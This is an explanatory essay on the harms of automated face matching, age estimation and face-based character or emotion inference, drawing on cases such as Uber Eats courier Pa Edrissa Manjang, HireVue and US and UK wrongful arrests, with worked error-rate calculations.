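The same failure rate can do very different amounts of harm. Someone refused by one bank's app can apply to another bank, though they may fail there too if both use the same vendor. Someone claiming unemployment benefits can apply to only one agency and has usually just lost their income. Several US states introduced face checks for unemployment claims during the pandemic, when fraudulent claims rose sharply. A system as good as Marmot would refuse about 10,500 of every 100,000 rightful claimants on the first try.

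Welfare payments may also require a check every month. Aadhaar, India's national identity system, stores each person's facial photograph, fingerprints and iris scans, and agencies can use a live picture to confirm who is collecting a payment or a food ration. Suppose a check of this kind refuses 1 per cent of rightful recipients each month. If the failures are random, about 11 per cent of recipients will be refused at least once in a year, and most of them will succeed the next time. If the same people fail every month, that 1 per cent will never get their payments or rations unless an official overrides the software, while the other recipients never notice a problem.

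The monthly failure rate is 1 per cent in both cases. An agency should therefore publish the share of attempts that fail, how many people fail repeatedly, and how many of those people eventually get paid. Old enrolment photographs make repeated failure more likely, particularly for people who enrolled as children or whose faces have changed through illness.

Lenders normally run a face check before considering whether an applicant can repay. The check establishes who she is, unlike software that claims to infer creditworthiness from a face. A false non-match is not evidence about her finances, but it can still prevent her from getting the loan. The harm could last longer if the lender records the failure as suspected fraud and other lenders see the record. A lender can avoid this by recording "identity not confirmed" unless it has separate evidence of deception.

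### Pa Edrissa Manjang's missing reviewer

A mismatch led to an accusation against Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The app required couriers to take a selfie, which Microsoft's software compared with their account picture. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, he didn't regularly have to take selfies at first, but the checks became more frequent. The Sunday Post reported that he often had to resubmit pictures although his appearance hadn't changed.

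In 2021 Uber told Manjang that it would remove his account because of "continued mismatches". Elliott (2023), in *Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd [2022]*, dates the permanent suspension to April and says the notice concerned "sharing" his account, which means letting somebody else work under his name.

Repeated mismatches between a courier's selfies and account picture are poor evidence that the courier is sharing the account. Suppose two couriers in 1,000 share their accounts, and another two have account pictures so bad that the software keeps failing to recognise them. Both groups will have much the same record, so a courier with repeated mismatches is as likely to be honest as to be sharing. Asking for more selfies won't help, because both groups will keep failing. A video call in which the courier shows a passport and takes a new account picture could settle the question in a few minutes.

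Uber told the BBC that its process "includes robust human review" so that it doesn't make decisions about livelihoods without oversight. Manjang claimed that nobody had reviewed his checks, although Uber used people to review other accounts, according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats driver to amend lawsuit alleging racial bias by app's biometric*. He argued that deactivating accounts without a final human check was indirect discrimination. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, helped to pay for his case. Its *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* attributes his removal to a failed check and then an automated process.

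An employment judge refused to throw the case out. In a passage quoted by Manjang's union, ADCU, the judge noted that the reasons Uber gave the tribunal for the deactivation were inconsistent with those it had given Manjang, which Uber blamed on human error. That explanation implies that a person was involved somewhere, but not that anyone looked at his face, since someone could send out the wrong letter without reviewing the decision.

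Manjang brought his claim in October 2021 and settled it in March 2024, according to *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024). The union says Uber quietly reinstated him after he filed the claim, so he was locked out for at least five months. Moss writes that ethnically biased technology led to the suspension, but the parties settled before the final hearing (BCLP, *UK HR Two Minute Monthly*, 2024), so the tribunal never ruled on whether the software was biased.

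The case is stronger evidence about how failed checks are handled than about the algorithm. The chair of the equality commission said that Manjang didn't know his account was being deactivated and had no clear and effective way to challenge the technology. He had to sue to find out what had happened. Even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, some couriers would still fail its checks and need a person to hear their objections.

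US delivery workers have made similar complaints. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* reports that some lost access to their accounts when face recognition failed after they changed their appearance. Another man, whose account Uber Eats had deactivated without explanation, went to the company's offices but got no information. Going to an office helps only if the staff can see the reason for a decision and are allowed to reverse it.

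### Estimating an age

An age check needs only a face classifier, so nobody has to keep the picture. Age estimates can't be perfect, because people of the same age look different. The operator therefore sets the threshold some years above the legal age to keep most children out. The gap between the two ages is called a buffer.

The table shows the chance of passing a check for a legal age of 18 at three possible thresholds, assuming that age estimates are correct on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years.

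| True age | Line at 18 | Line at 21 | Line at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 18 | 50% | 16% | 1% |
| 22 | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |

With the age threshold set at 21, the software admits a 17-year-old 9 per cent of the time and refuses a 22-year-old 37 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 25 cuts the 17-year-old's chance of passing to 0.4 per cent but increases the 22-year-old's chance of refusal to 84 per cent. With this larger buffer, most young adults, including nearly every 18-year-old, need the fallback check even though they are entitled to enter.

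Three years is a realistic figure for good software and corresponds to a mean absolute error (the average size of the mistake in either direction) of about 2.4 years. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's tests. In the August 2025 edition, the errors for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years on photographs from immigration offices. On an older set of visa photographs, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in the evaluation's first round.

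Performance also depends heavily on the type of photograph. One of Yoti's algorithms had an error of 2.4 years on police mugshots and 4.3 years on border photographs. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, a 17-year-old would pass an age threshold of 25 about 7 per cent of the time with border photographs, compared with 0.4 per cent with mugshots. NIST's tests also leave out make-up and disguises, which a teenager might well use to get in.

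Hanaoka and colleagues warn that mean error is the wrong measure for an age gate, because it doesn't show how often the software greatly overestimates someone's age. They run a "Challenge 25" test, which counts how often people aged 14 to 17 get an estimate above 25. In May 2024 the rates on the immigration office photographs ranged from 4.7 per cent for the best algorithm to 35.3 per cent for the worst, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7 per cent, plus or minus one point, for an algorithm from Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

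That is a big improvement, but the rate is still about four times the table's prediction for a 17-year-old, even though the test also includes younger children. Real software apparently makes more large overestimates than a bell curve would. Operators should therefore use measured pass rates for each age to set a threshold, and treat a calculation like the one above as optimistic.

In the same update, an algorithm from Entrust had false negative rates of 6.0 per cent for females and 12.8 per cent for males, meaning that it estimated those shares of people who were old enough to be below the line. These were the lowest and second-lowest rates so far. The rate depends on the ages in the sample, because the software rarely mistakes a 50-year-old for a teenager. A nightclub, with its younger customers, would refuse a much larger share of people than a supermarket using the same software and line.

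### Australia, Britain and the limit of 16

Before its minimum age for social media took effect, the Australian government paid for a trial of more than 60 age-check technologies from 48 vendors. Its *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* presents the results as evidence that age checks are effective in protecting children. The trial's report qualifies this for face-based checks, describing a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of the age threshold where errors are more common, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*. It says the chance of a false decision falls towards zero outside a reasonable buffer.

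Biometric Update concludes that a site for adults should probably set its threshold at an estimated age of 21. If the estimates have a standard deviation of three years, that still lets in one 17-year-old in 11. That rate isn't close to zero, though it may be acceptable for some purposes.

A minimum age of 16 is harder to enforce with a buffer. With the threshold at 16 and the same three-year standard deviation, the software admits 37 per cent of 15-year-olds and refuses half of those who have just turned 16. With the threshold at 19, it admits only 9 per cent of 15-year-olds but refuses 84 per cent of those who have just turned 16. Many 16-year-olds don't have a driving licence to prove their age, whereas a 22-year-old can usually show one.

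The trial's report accepts that false negatives "will be inevitable" and that platforms will need other methods to correct them, according to Identity Week's *Australia's under 16 social media ban*. Squire Patton Boggs' *New report tests digital age checks in Australia* gives the example of TikTok, where a user can appeal by taking a selfie with an identity document, asking a parent or guardian to consent, or taking a photograph with them. Teenagers without documents can therefore appeal through a parent or guardian, but not if that adult is absent or refuses. Appealing also requires more personal information than the original age estimate did. The trial found some providers preparing to keep more data than necessary because they expected regulators to ask for it.

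Australia's age limit for social media accounts took effect in December 2025, and Britain has required strong age checks on pornography sites since July 2025. Counts of closed accounts and completed checks are weak evidence of how well either rule works. A closed account may have belonged to a 14-year-old or to a young-looking adult, and a child who reaches a site through another country may never take the check. To measure how often checks wrongly admit or refuse people, a regulator could ask a random sample of users, including those who passed, to prove their ages. It should also count how many wrongly refused users get their accounts back, and how long that takes.

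### Speed and fraud

Operators value automatic checks because they are quick and work at any hour. *Part D* of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial calls age estimation "fast, low-friction". That is fair for a 40-year-old visiting an adult site, who can pass without finding her passport. For someone the software refuses, the check adds a delay and may still leave her without access.

The way an operator measures speed can hide long waits for some applicants. Suppose 895 of 1,000 applicants finish in three minutes and the other 105 wait two weeks for a person to look at their documents. The median time is three minutes, while the average is about a day and a half. An operator that reports only the time of successful checks would omit the two-week waits.

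If 20 of the 1,000 applicants are fraudsters and the software refuses all of them, along with 10.5 per cent of the genuine applicants, it refuses 123 people, of whom 103 are genuine. An operator that counted every refusal as a prevented fraud would overstate the number prevented about sixfold. To find out how much fraud the check prevented, the operator would have to investigate a sample of refused applicants and compare losses with those under the alternative.

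Fatima and colleagues point out that asking people for a name, date of birth and social security number is more open to fraud than a face check, and that attending in person is less convenient. Identity theft can cause the victim months of trouble. So a face check that refuses one genuine applicant in ten may still be worth having for an online service if those applicants have a quick way through. The check would be much harder to defend if a refusal were final.

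### What happens after a refusal

In the next table, two imaginary services each receive 10,000 rightful applicants. One has poor software and a good help desk, and the other has good software and a slow appeals process by post.

| | Help desk | Postal appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the software | 1,000 | 100 |
| Get through the fallback | 990, after ten minutes | 50, after three weeks |
| Never get the service | 10 | 50 |

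The better software refuses a tenth as many people, but the service using it ends up shutting out five times as many. A test that measured only the software would rank that service far ahead. The table does not include the cost of the help desk, which is a good reason to improve the software too, but an operator can't claim the savings from automation while treating the desk as optional.

Reviewers who handle refusals also see a very different mix of applicants from the one the software checks. In the fraud example, 84 per cent of the people refused were genuine, so reviewers who treat a refusal as proof of fraud will repeat most of the software's mistakes. They also should not just compare the same selfie with the same licence, because passport officers in the face-matching experiments did no better than untrained people. New evidence is more useful, such as a better picture, another document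 or a phone call to somebody who knows the applicant.

NIST describes a fallback that could supply such evidence. A "trusted referee", trained and tested every year on comparing faces, can meet the applicant in person or by video and make a decision based on her circumstances. The company must record why it used a referee, what evidence the applicant presented and, if the referee turned her down, why. The company can also accept an "applicant reference", a person who has proved their own identity and vouches for hers. This could help someone who is homeless or has lost everything in a flood and can't provide more documents.

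An applicant can also receive a code that lets her start online and finish at a desk without repeating the whole process. These are good ideas, but most are optional. A company could offer a complaints form and no referees and still comply with the guidelines, as long as it documented how it handled errors.

A lenient fallback for people the face check refuses can attract fraudsters, who will use whichever route is easiest. NIST warns that forged video can fool both software and staff on live calls, and it requires staff to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between her face and the camera. For large payments, an in-person check is safer, but some applicants live far away and can't travel. An operator could offer both video calls and in-person checks, and pay a small amount of benefit while it investigates, so that a false non-match doesn't leave a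 rightful claimant with nothing to live on.

For recurring checks, like Uber's, the fallback should also correct the cause of the failure. If a reviewer confirms that a courier is the account holder but leaves the old picture on file, the software will probably refuse him again on his next shift. The operator should replace the picture, remove the earlier mismatches from his record and let him keep working during the review unless it has other evidence of account sharing. This would risk a few more days of work by someone using a borrowed account, but for most deliveries that is much less harmful than an honest courier losing months of income.

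## Studies that read character or emotion from faces, in hiring and credit

No document shows whether a job applicant is conscientious or a borrower trustworthy, so nobody can check an estimate of these qualities the way a border officer checks a face match against a passport or a shop assistant checks an age estimate against a driving licence. Developers who want to estimate such qualities from a face therefore train a classifier on a proxy label, something they can record that is supposed to stand in for the quality.

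| What the software claims to detect | A typical proxy label | What a correct prediction shows |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | strangers' impressions of a photograph | how strangers see the person |
| Personality | the person's answers to a questionnaire | how she describes herself |
| Emotion | the word an onlooker picks for an expression | what onlookers would call it |
| Employability | a manager's rating | how a manager would rate her |
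| Criminality | a criminal record | whether a court convicted her |

*First Impressions* (2018), a survey of software that estimates personality from images, explains that researchers generally measure accuracy by how closely the output matches observers' judgments. If most observers think a woman looks unfriendly but her colleagues find her kind, software that calls her unfriendly counts as correct. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which presents one such system, says that the system's scores reflect perceived impressions rather than intrinsic personality and warns against using them for high-stakes decisions.

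An employer can still set a threshold of 0.70 on such a score, apply it to everyone and measure error rates to three decimal places, but those rates show only how closely the score matches the labels. Human review is also weaker here than in face matching. A reviewer who doubts a match can ask for a passport, but a recruiter who doubts a "conscientiousness" score can only watch the same video and form another impression, which may be the same as the observers'.

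### What a weak correlation buys

Suppose a face score predicts job performance with a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An employer has 1,000 applicants and hires the 200 with the highest scores. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the results compare with choosing 200 at random as follows.

| Among 200 people hired | Lottery | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
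|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the average applicant | 100 | 111 | 134 |
| Among the best 200 of all applicants | 40 | 48 | 66 |
| Best 200 applicants turned away | 160 | 152 | 134 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the employer hires eight more of the best applicants than it would by lottery and still rejects 152 of them. The average hire is only 0.14 standard deviations better than the average applicant. An applicant who scores exactly at the cut-off would outperform one with an average score about 52 per cent of the time, so a rejection is very weak evidence of how well someone would have performed.

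### Personality scores and business graduates' careers

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of face scores and careers. It used software to score the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people with MBAs from 110 US business schools. Other researchers had trained the software on volunteers' photographs and questionnaires. In their validation sample, the photo scores had correlations of 0.14 to 0.36 with the volunteers' own answers, so the scores accounted for 2 to 13 per cent of the variation in what people said about themselves.

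Guenzel and colleagues then looked for combinations of traits that went with higher pay in the first job after the degree. Men in the top fifth for the most "desirable" combination earned 8.4 per cent more than men in the bottom fifth, and the gap for women was 11.8 per cent. After adjustments for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph, the gaps fell to 4.3 per cent for men and 4.7 per cent for women. The adjusted gap for men is larger than the 3.5 per cent gap between Black and white men in the same data.

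That comparison overstates the power of the scores, because it compares a gap between the two ends of a scale with a gap between the averages of two groups. Given how widely pay varies in this sample, a 4.3 per cent pay gap between the top and bottom fifths corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.03. The face scores alone accounted for 0.1 per cent of the variation in the rank of the business school attended among men and 1.2 per cent among women. The figure for women is equivalent to a correlation of 0.11, about the same as in the hiring example.

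The method of calculating the gaps also has a problem. It uses the same pay data to decide which traits are desirable and to measure the gap, so it produces a gap even if the scores are random, and the gap tends to be larger in smaller samples. In a separate sample of 217 women from top schools, the method gave a gap of 15.5 per cent even though none of the five traits had a statistically significant relationship with pay. The main results are unlikely to be pure chance, because the main sample is very large and extraversion has a clear relationship with first pay for both sexes.

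The pay figures are also estimates. Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, calculates them from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two colleagues who match on all of these get the same figure even if one does much better work, so the study can't show that face scores predict job performance.

The software's predictions may reflect the graduates' character or how other people treat them. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that genes and hormones may shape both face and character, and that character may also develop in response to how others treat a person. But if recruiters prefer confident-looking faces, software that recognises such faces will predict careers without detecting anything about character. Adjusting for attractiveness does not rule this out, because attractiveness is only one of the impressions a face can give.

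They found that scores from two photographs of the same person, taken on average eight years apart, were fairly consistent, which helps rule out lighting and camera quality as the whole explanation. This doesn't show that the scores measure personality, because physical features such as nose shape are also consistent over time. In the 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues add that people earn more when their scores suit the demands of their occupation, which could again be due to temperament or to employers preferring a certain look for a certain job.

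Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* puts the study in the tradition of phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the skull. Guenzel and colleagues say they are not advocating using these scores in hiring. One of their objections would hold even if the scores were accurate. Someone who works to become more conscientious may succeed and still have the same face, so an employer relying on the scores would never see the change.

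### Borrowers who look trustworthy

Credit offers a better test, because a lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid. *Trust and Credit* (Duarte, Siegel and Young, 2012) used photographs from a peer-to-peer lending site, where individuals lend to strangers. Borrowers who looked more trustworthy were more likely to get their loans. They also had better credit scores and defaulted less often.

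In a 2009 draft, Duarte and colleagues estimated how much lenders favored borrowers who looked trustworthy. After accounting for income, education, employment, credit profile and physical attractiveness, they found that a trustworthy-looking borrower could offer an interest rate 1.82 percentage points lower than a less trustworthy-looking one and have the same chance of funding. On a $10,000 loan, that is about $180 in the first year.

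The finding on loan defaults is the strongest evidence in this literature that first impressions can carry some information about behaviour, but it is less clear what that information is or where it comes from. People whom others have distrusted for years may have worse jobs and less money to fall back on, and a higher interest rate makes any loan harder to repay. Rice Business' *Trust Me On This* says that nobody knows how appearance, treatment by others and behaviour interact. The trustworthy-looking borrowers also had better credit scores, so a lender that already uses credit scores would gain less from judging faces.

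Other studies disagree about which faces lenders favour. In *Love & Loans*, Ravina (2007) found that on the lending site Prosper, borrowers with above-average looks were 1.41 percentage points more likely to get a loan. In an experiment described in Fordham Now's *When Beauty Doesn’t Pay*, more attractive applicants were less likely to get a loan, mainly because male lenders turned down attractive men. Software trained on lenders' past choices would learn whichever preference those lenders had.

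In all of these studies, the lenders were people looking at photographs. Evidence that lenders use software to judge character from faces is thin. The best-known example is Ping An, a Chinese financial group, which said in the late 2010s that it analysed applicants' fleeting facial movements during video interviews to help detect dishonesty. The company's own account doesn't establish how many loan decisions depended on the analysis or whether it reduced defaults.

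### Emotions and facial movements

Some companies have claimed that their interview software can read emotions from faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on whether emotions show on the face. They concluded, according to APS's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, that a smile, scowl or frown isn't enough to tell with confidence whether someone is happy, angry or sad.

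A scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people scowl most of the time and people who aren't angry rarely do. Barrett told The Times that people scowl on only about 25 per cent of the occasions when they are angry (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019). Suppose a set of video interviews contains 1,000 moments, and applicants are angry in 20 of them. At that rate, they would scowl in five of the 20. If they also scowl in 5 per cent of the other 980, perhaps because they are concentrating, that adds 49 scowls. Software that treats every scowl as anger would miss three quarters of the angry moments, and about 91 per cent of its reports of anger would be wrong.

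Professional actors don't follow the stereotypes either. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors posed in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with facial movements that were even moderately consistent and distinctive. People judged the emotion in a photograph differently when they also saw the scenario.

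*Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019), published in the same issue as the review, takes a more optimistic view and proposes replacing the six basic emotions with a much richer classification. If the proposal is right, some of the poor results may come from forcing many kinds of expression into six categories, and a classifier with more categories might do better. An employer would still have to show that the emotion matters to the job, because an applicant correctly identified as nervous may be nervous about interviews but calm at work.

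### HireVue, with and without the face

The best-documented use in hiring is by HireVue, a US company whose customers ask applicants to record video answers to set questions. According to the privacy group EPIC (2021), HireVue claimed to measure traits including "cognitive ability", "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence". EPIC complained to the FTC in November 2019, arguing that the system was unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

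In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis from its screening assessments (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). The company's chief data scientist attributed this to HireVue's own research (Zuloaga, 2021, *Industry leadership*). According to that research, what could be seen on the video had far less to do with performance in most jobs than what applicants said, and it added little once the software analysed their words.

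*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports the company's figures, in which nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 per cent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. If a model had a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, and those shares applied to the correlation, removing the nonverbal data would reduce it to about 0.299 or 0.288. HireVue's chief executive told Kahn that the gain wasn't worth the concern about bias. Pressure from critics clearly played a part, but the company's account is also unusually direct evidence from a seller that the face was nearly useless for predicting job performance.

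HireVue published two audits of its assessments. One, by the consultancy ORCAA (2021), used the four-fifths rule, which flags a problem when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. If half the men pass, at least 40 per cent of the women should. This is a useful check for discrimination, but random selection would normally pass it too, so it can't show that a test picks good employees. *HireVue IO Psychology Audit* (Landers, 2021) examined how HireVue designs and validates its assessments and, according to HireVue, found no weaknesses that critically undermined the approach. That is reassuring about the company's general practice, but it doesn't justify using a component that the company's own research found to have little value.

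Kahn reports that only about 20 per cent of customers used automated scoring at the time, and that the others had people watch the videos. Those people could also see the applicants' faces, and nobody had measured how much that influenced them.

A later complaint about HireVue concerns captions and speech recognition rather than faces. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed it in March 2025 for D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the software company Intuit for five tax seasons and applied for promotion. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), HireVue's interview lacked subtitles for some of the spoken content, and Intuit didn't provide the human captioner she had asked for. The ACLU also argues that speech recognition software probably transcribed her deaf accent badly and so lowered her score. It cites research in which such systems got half the words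 wrong on average for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. After an automated rejection, D.K. received feedback advising her to "practice active listening".

The complaint does not allege that HireVue analysed her face. Its claims are allegations, and it infers a low score without including one. But they show how the validity problem can remain after facial analysis is removed. If the transcript is wrong, the score measures how well the software understood her, and an employer who reads only the score has no way to notice the error.

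It is hard to establish how many employers still score faces. Guenzel and colleagues write that various firms use AI to evaluate personality, but that the firms' algorithms are largely proprietary and opaque. The European Union has since banned most emotion recognition at work, though the ban doesn't show how common the practice was.

### Criminals and liars

The same faults have worse consequences when the label is "criminal". In *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (2016), the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained classifiers on 1,856 photographs of Chinese men, 730 of whom they labelled criminals. Their best classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time.

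Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov replied in *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017) that, in the examples Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals wore white collars and seemed to smile slightly, while the criminals frowned. The criminals' photographs also came from police sources, while Wu and Zhang collected the others from the internet, so a classifier could score well by learning the difference between the two collections. Even if all the photographs had been taken the same way, criminal records would still depend on whom police arrest and courts convict. If jurors distrust certain faces, the classifier will learn their prejudice. Wu and Zhang answered that they had intended the work as academic research, not for law enforcement.

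Even with better photographs, the software wouldn't be usable for screening the public. If one person in 100 were a criminal, and the software flagged 90 per cent of criminals and 10 per cent of everyone else, about 92 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent.

iBorderCtrl, a research project funded by the European Union between 2016 and 2019, tried to detect lies. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard through a webcam, and software analysed tiny facial movements for signs of deception. The plan was to pass a risk score to a human guard, who would make the decision. The project ran pilots with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, and it didn't lead to routine use at those borders.

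In an early test of the lie detector, 32 participants took part, some of whom were told to lie, and it was right about three quarters of the time. Acting out a lie for researchers is a poor substitute for smuggling something past a guard. Even if the accuracy held at a border, and 100 of every 100,000 travellers lied, the software would flag 75 of them along with nearly 25,000 honest people. A guard who questioned the people flagged would learn almost nothing from the flag itself, and might treat honest travellers with more suspicion because of it.

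### The case for such tools, and what would test it

The best argument for these tools is that people choose badly without them. Kahn points out that the alternative to software like HireVue's is ordinary hiring, which may be close to arbitrary. The lenders in Duarte and colleagues' study judged faces without software. Software would at least be consistent and could be tested, as with face matching. Guenzel and colleagues add that applicants can fake a personality questionnaire more easily than a face.

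Weak predictions can also be worth money. If a standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year, the 200 people hired in the earlier example would together produce about $560,000 a year more than 200 people chosen by lottery. An employer could rationally want that, but much of the harm would fall on the 152 excellent applicants it turned away, and they would face the same harm at every other employer that bought the same software.

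Photographs do contain some real information about people. *AI, Entrepreneurs, and Privacy* (2024) reports that deep learning is better than people at telling from pictures who is an entrepreneur. Anyone can check whether a person is an entrepreneur, which makes this a better label than an impression of personality. But the model may rely partly on how founders dress and pose, and recognising people who have already founded companies is a different task from identifying who would be good at it.

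To find out whether a face score works, an employer would have to score applicants, hide the scores from everyone involved in hiring and managing them, and hire by its usual method. A year or two later it would compare the scores with performance. Managers' ratings are a poor measure for this purpose, because managers see the same faces and may share the same prejudices. Sales, error rates or anonymously marked work would be better. The employer would also need to check that:

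- the score adds something to a structured interview and a work sample, and isn't merely correlated with performance on its own
- the prediction disappears when the developer blanks out the face and leaves the clothes and background
- different photographs of one applicant fall on the same side of the threshold
- the score predicts performance about equally well for each ethnic group, for women and men, and for people with facial differences or disabilities.

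A study would need about 780 hires to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and about 8,700 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.03. A small employer can't run a study that large alone, so it would have to rely on the vendor's evidence, ideally checked by someone the vendor doesn't pay.

A lender can test its face score more easily, because repayment is recorded. It could lend to a small random sample of applicants whom the face score would reject but its ordinary credit rules would accept, charge them the same interest rate as everyone else, and count how many repay.

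## Wrongful arrests as case reports

Police may never learn that a face match led them to the wrong person. The public knows about these wrongful arrests mostly from people who sued or spoke to a reporter. Doctors would call these accounts a case series, meaning individual reports that can show how a harm happens but not how often.

### Nine, fourteen or seventeen

*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports at least nine US wrongful arrests linked to false matches as of March 2026. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, published in April by the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler, lists fourteen. Those arrests took place between February 2019 and August 2025, so the higher count doesn't reflect a rise that spring. Their list leaves out Jalil Richardson and another man in Jacksonville, Florida, and Alain Vizcay Osorio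 in Kentucky. Adding them brings the total to seventeen, although in one of these three cases the software matched the right face.

Cases can take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and the ACLU filed complaints on her behalf almost five years later. Someone who pleads guilty, or never learns that facial recognition software picked them out, may not appear on any list of known cases.

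No one knows how many US arrests have followed a face match. The federation reports that New York's police made 2,878 such arrests in their first five years of using the technology. If one in 100 of those was of the wrong person, New York alone would have had about 29 wrongful arrests, more than are known nationally. The known cases therefore don't show whether wrongful arrests are very rare or much more common but mostly hidden.

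Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, as were the first six people to report such an arrest. The higher false match rates for Black people found in laboratory tests could explain this pattern. So could an overrepresentation of Black people in arrest databases, or differences in whom police search for. A case series can't separate these causes.

### Five arrests

| Person and police force | Picture searched | Who checked before the arrest | Evidence against the match | Time in custody |
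|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | still from a shop's video | a guard, using a photo line-up | he was driving home from work | 30 hours |
| Kimberlee Williams, three Maryland counties | bank camera still | detectives, comparing photographs | social media posts from Oklahoma | 6 months |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo | photo on a fake military ID | police in two cities | bank records from Tennessee | over 5 months |
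| Jalil Richardson, Jacksonville | car park video | two witnesses and a judge | timesheets from North Carolina | about 12 weeks |
| Alvi Choudhury, Thames Valley | CCTV still | officers, comparing pictures | work meetings in Southampton | nearly 10 hours |

Robert Williams's driving licence photo came up in a search for a man who had stolen from a Shinola watch shop in 2018, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Detroit police put his picture in a line-up and showed it to a security guard who hadn't witnessed the theft, as TechYes reported. The guard picked him, and police arrested him in January 2020. His lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

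In Kimberlee Williams's case, police didn't run the search. A bank investigator sent a picture of a woman making fraudulent withdrawals to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search with the picture and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The bank told Montgomery County police that she had been "identified" with facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. It told two other counties only that she was a suspect in the Montgomery case. All three counties then wanted Williams on the basis of one search by a stranger, though being wanted in three counties looks like strong evidence.

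ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* alleges that the detectives did nothing to corroborate the lead except compare photographs. Yu and Wessler add that nobody followed up a name on one of the fraudulent cheques. These accounts come from Williams's side, but the broad outline of the search and the warrants doesn't depend on her alibi.

Lipps's case began when a thief used a fake US Army identity card at banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched the photograph on the card, and the system returned a social media picture of Lipps, according to Wendela in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*. A Fargo detective then obtained a warrant. Lipps alleges in her complaint that she didn't resemble the woman on the banks' cameras and that no bank witness had identified her.

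US marshals arrested her in Tennessee on 14 July 2025, and she got out 163 days later, on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced the bank records. The match may not explain all of that time, as SocialMag's *Une grand-mère détenue six mois suite à une erreur de reconnaissance faciale* attributes the first 108 days to alleged probation violations in old, unrelated cases. Fargo's police chief apologised in March 2026, a week after his force had said it used the right safeguards. In its answer to her lawsuit, the city admits it had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition, but denies that the detective relied on the match alone (Biometric Update, *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*).

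Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, was in the Police National Database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. When Thames Valley Police searched for a burglar filmed in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, the software returned his custody photograph. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he offered evidence of his work meetings, but officers took him into custody. He says the officers who came to interview him knew he wasn't the burglar once they had looked at the footage and his picture.

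The force apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying officers had made their "own visual assessment" after the match. If his account is right, officers who had just received the match reached the opposite conclusion from officers who saw him in person, though both groups compared much the same faces.

### Line-ups built around a lookalike

Richardson's case had the most human checks. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville told the sheriff's office that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from a stranger in a supermarket car park. An officer ran facial recognition on the surveillance footage, and the software returned Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an "85% match", according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

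The buyer and the buyer's brother picked Richardson from separate photo line-ups. Both had spent about half an hour with the seller. A judge signed the warrant. According to the sheriff's statement in Action News Jax's *JSO*, a second judge also found probable cause after a hearing at which Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again. Prosecutors dropped the charges when his lawyer supplied timesheets showing he had been at work nearly 400 miles away. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

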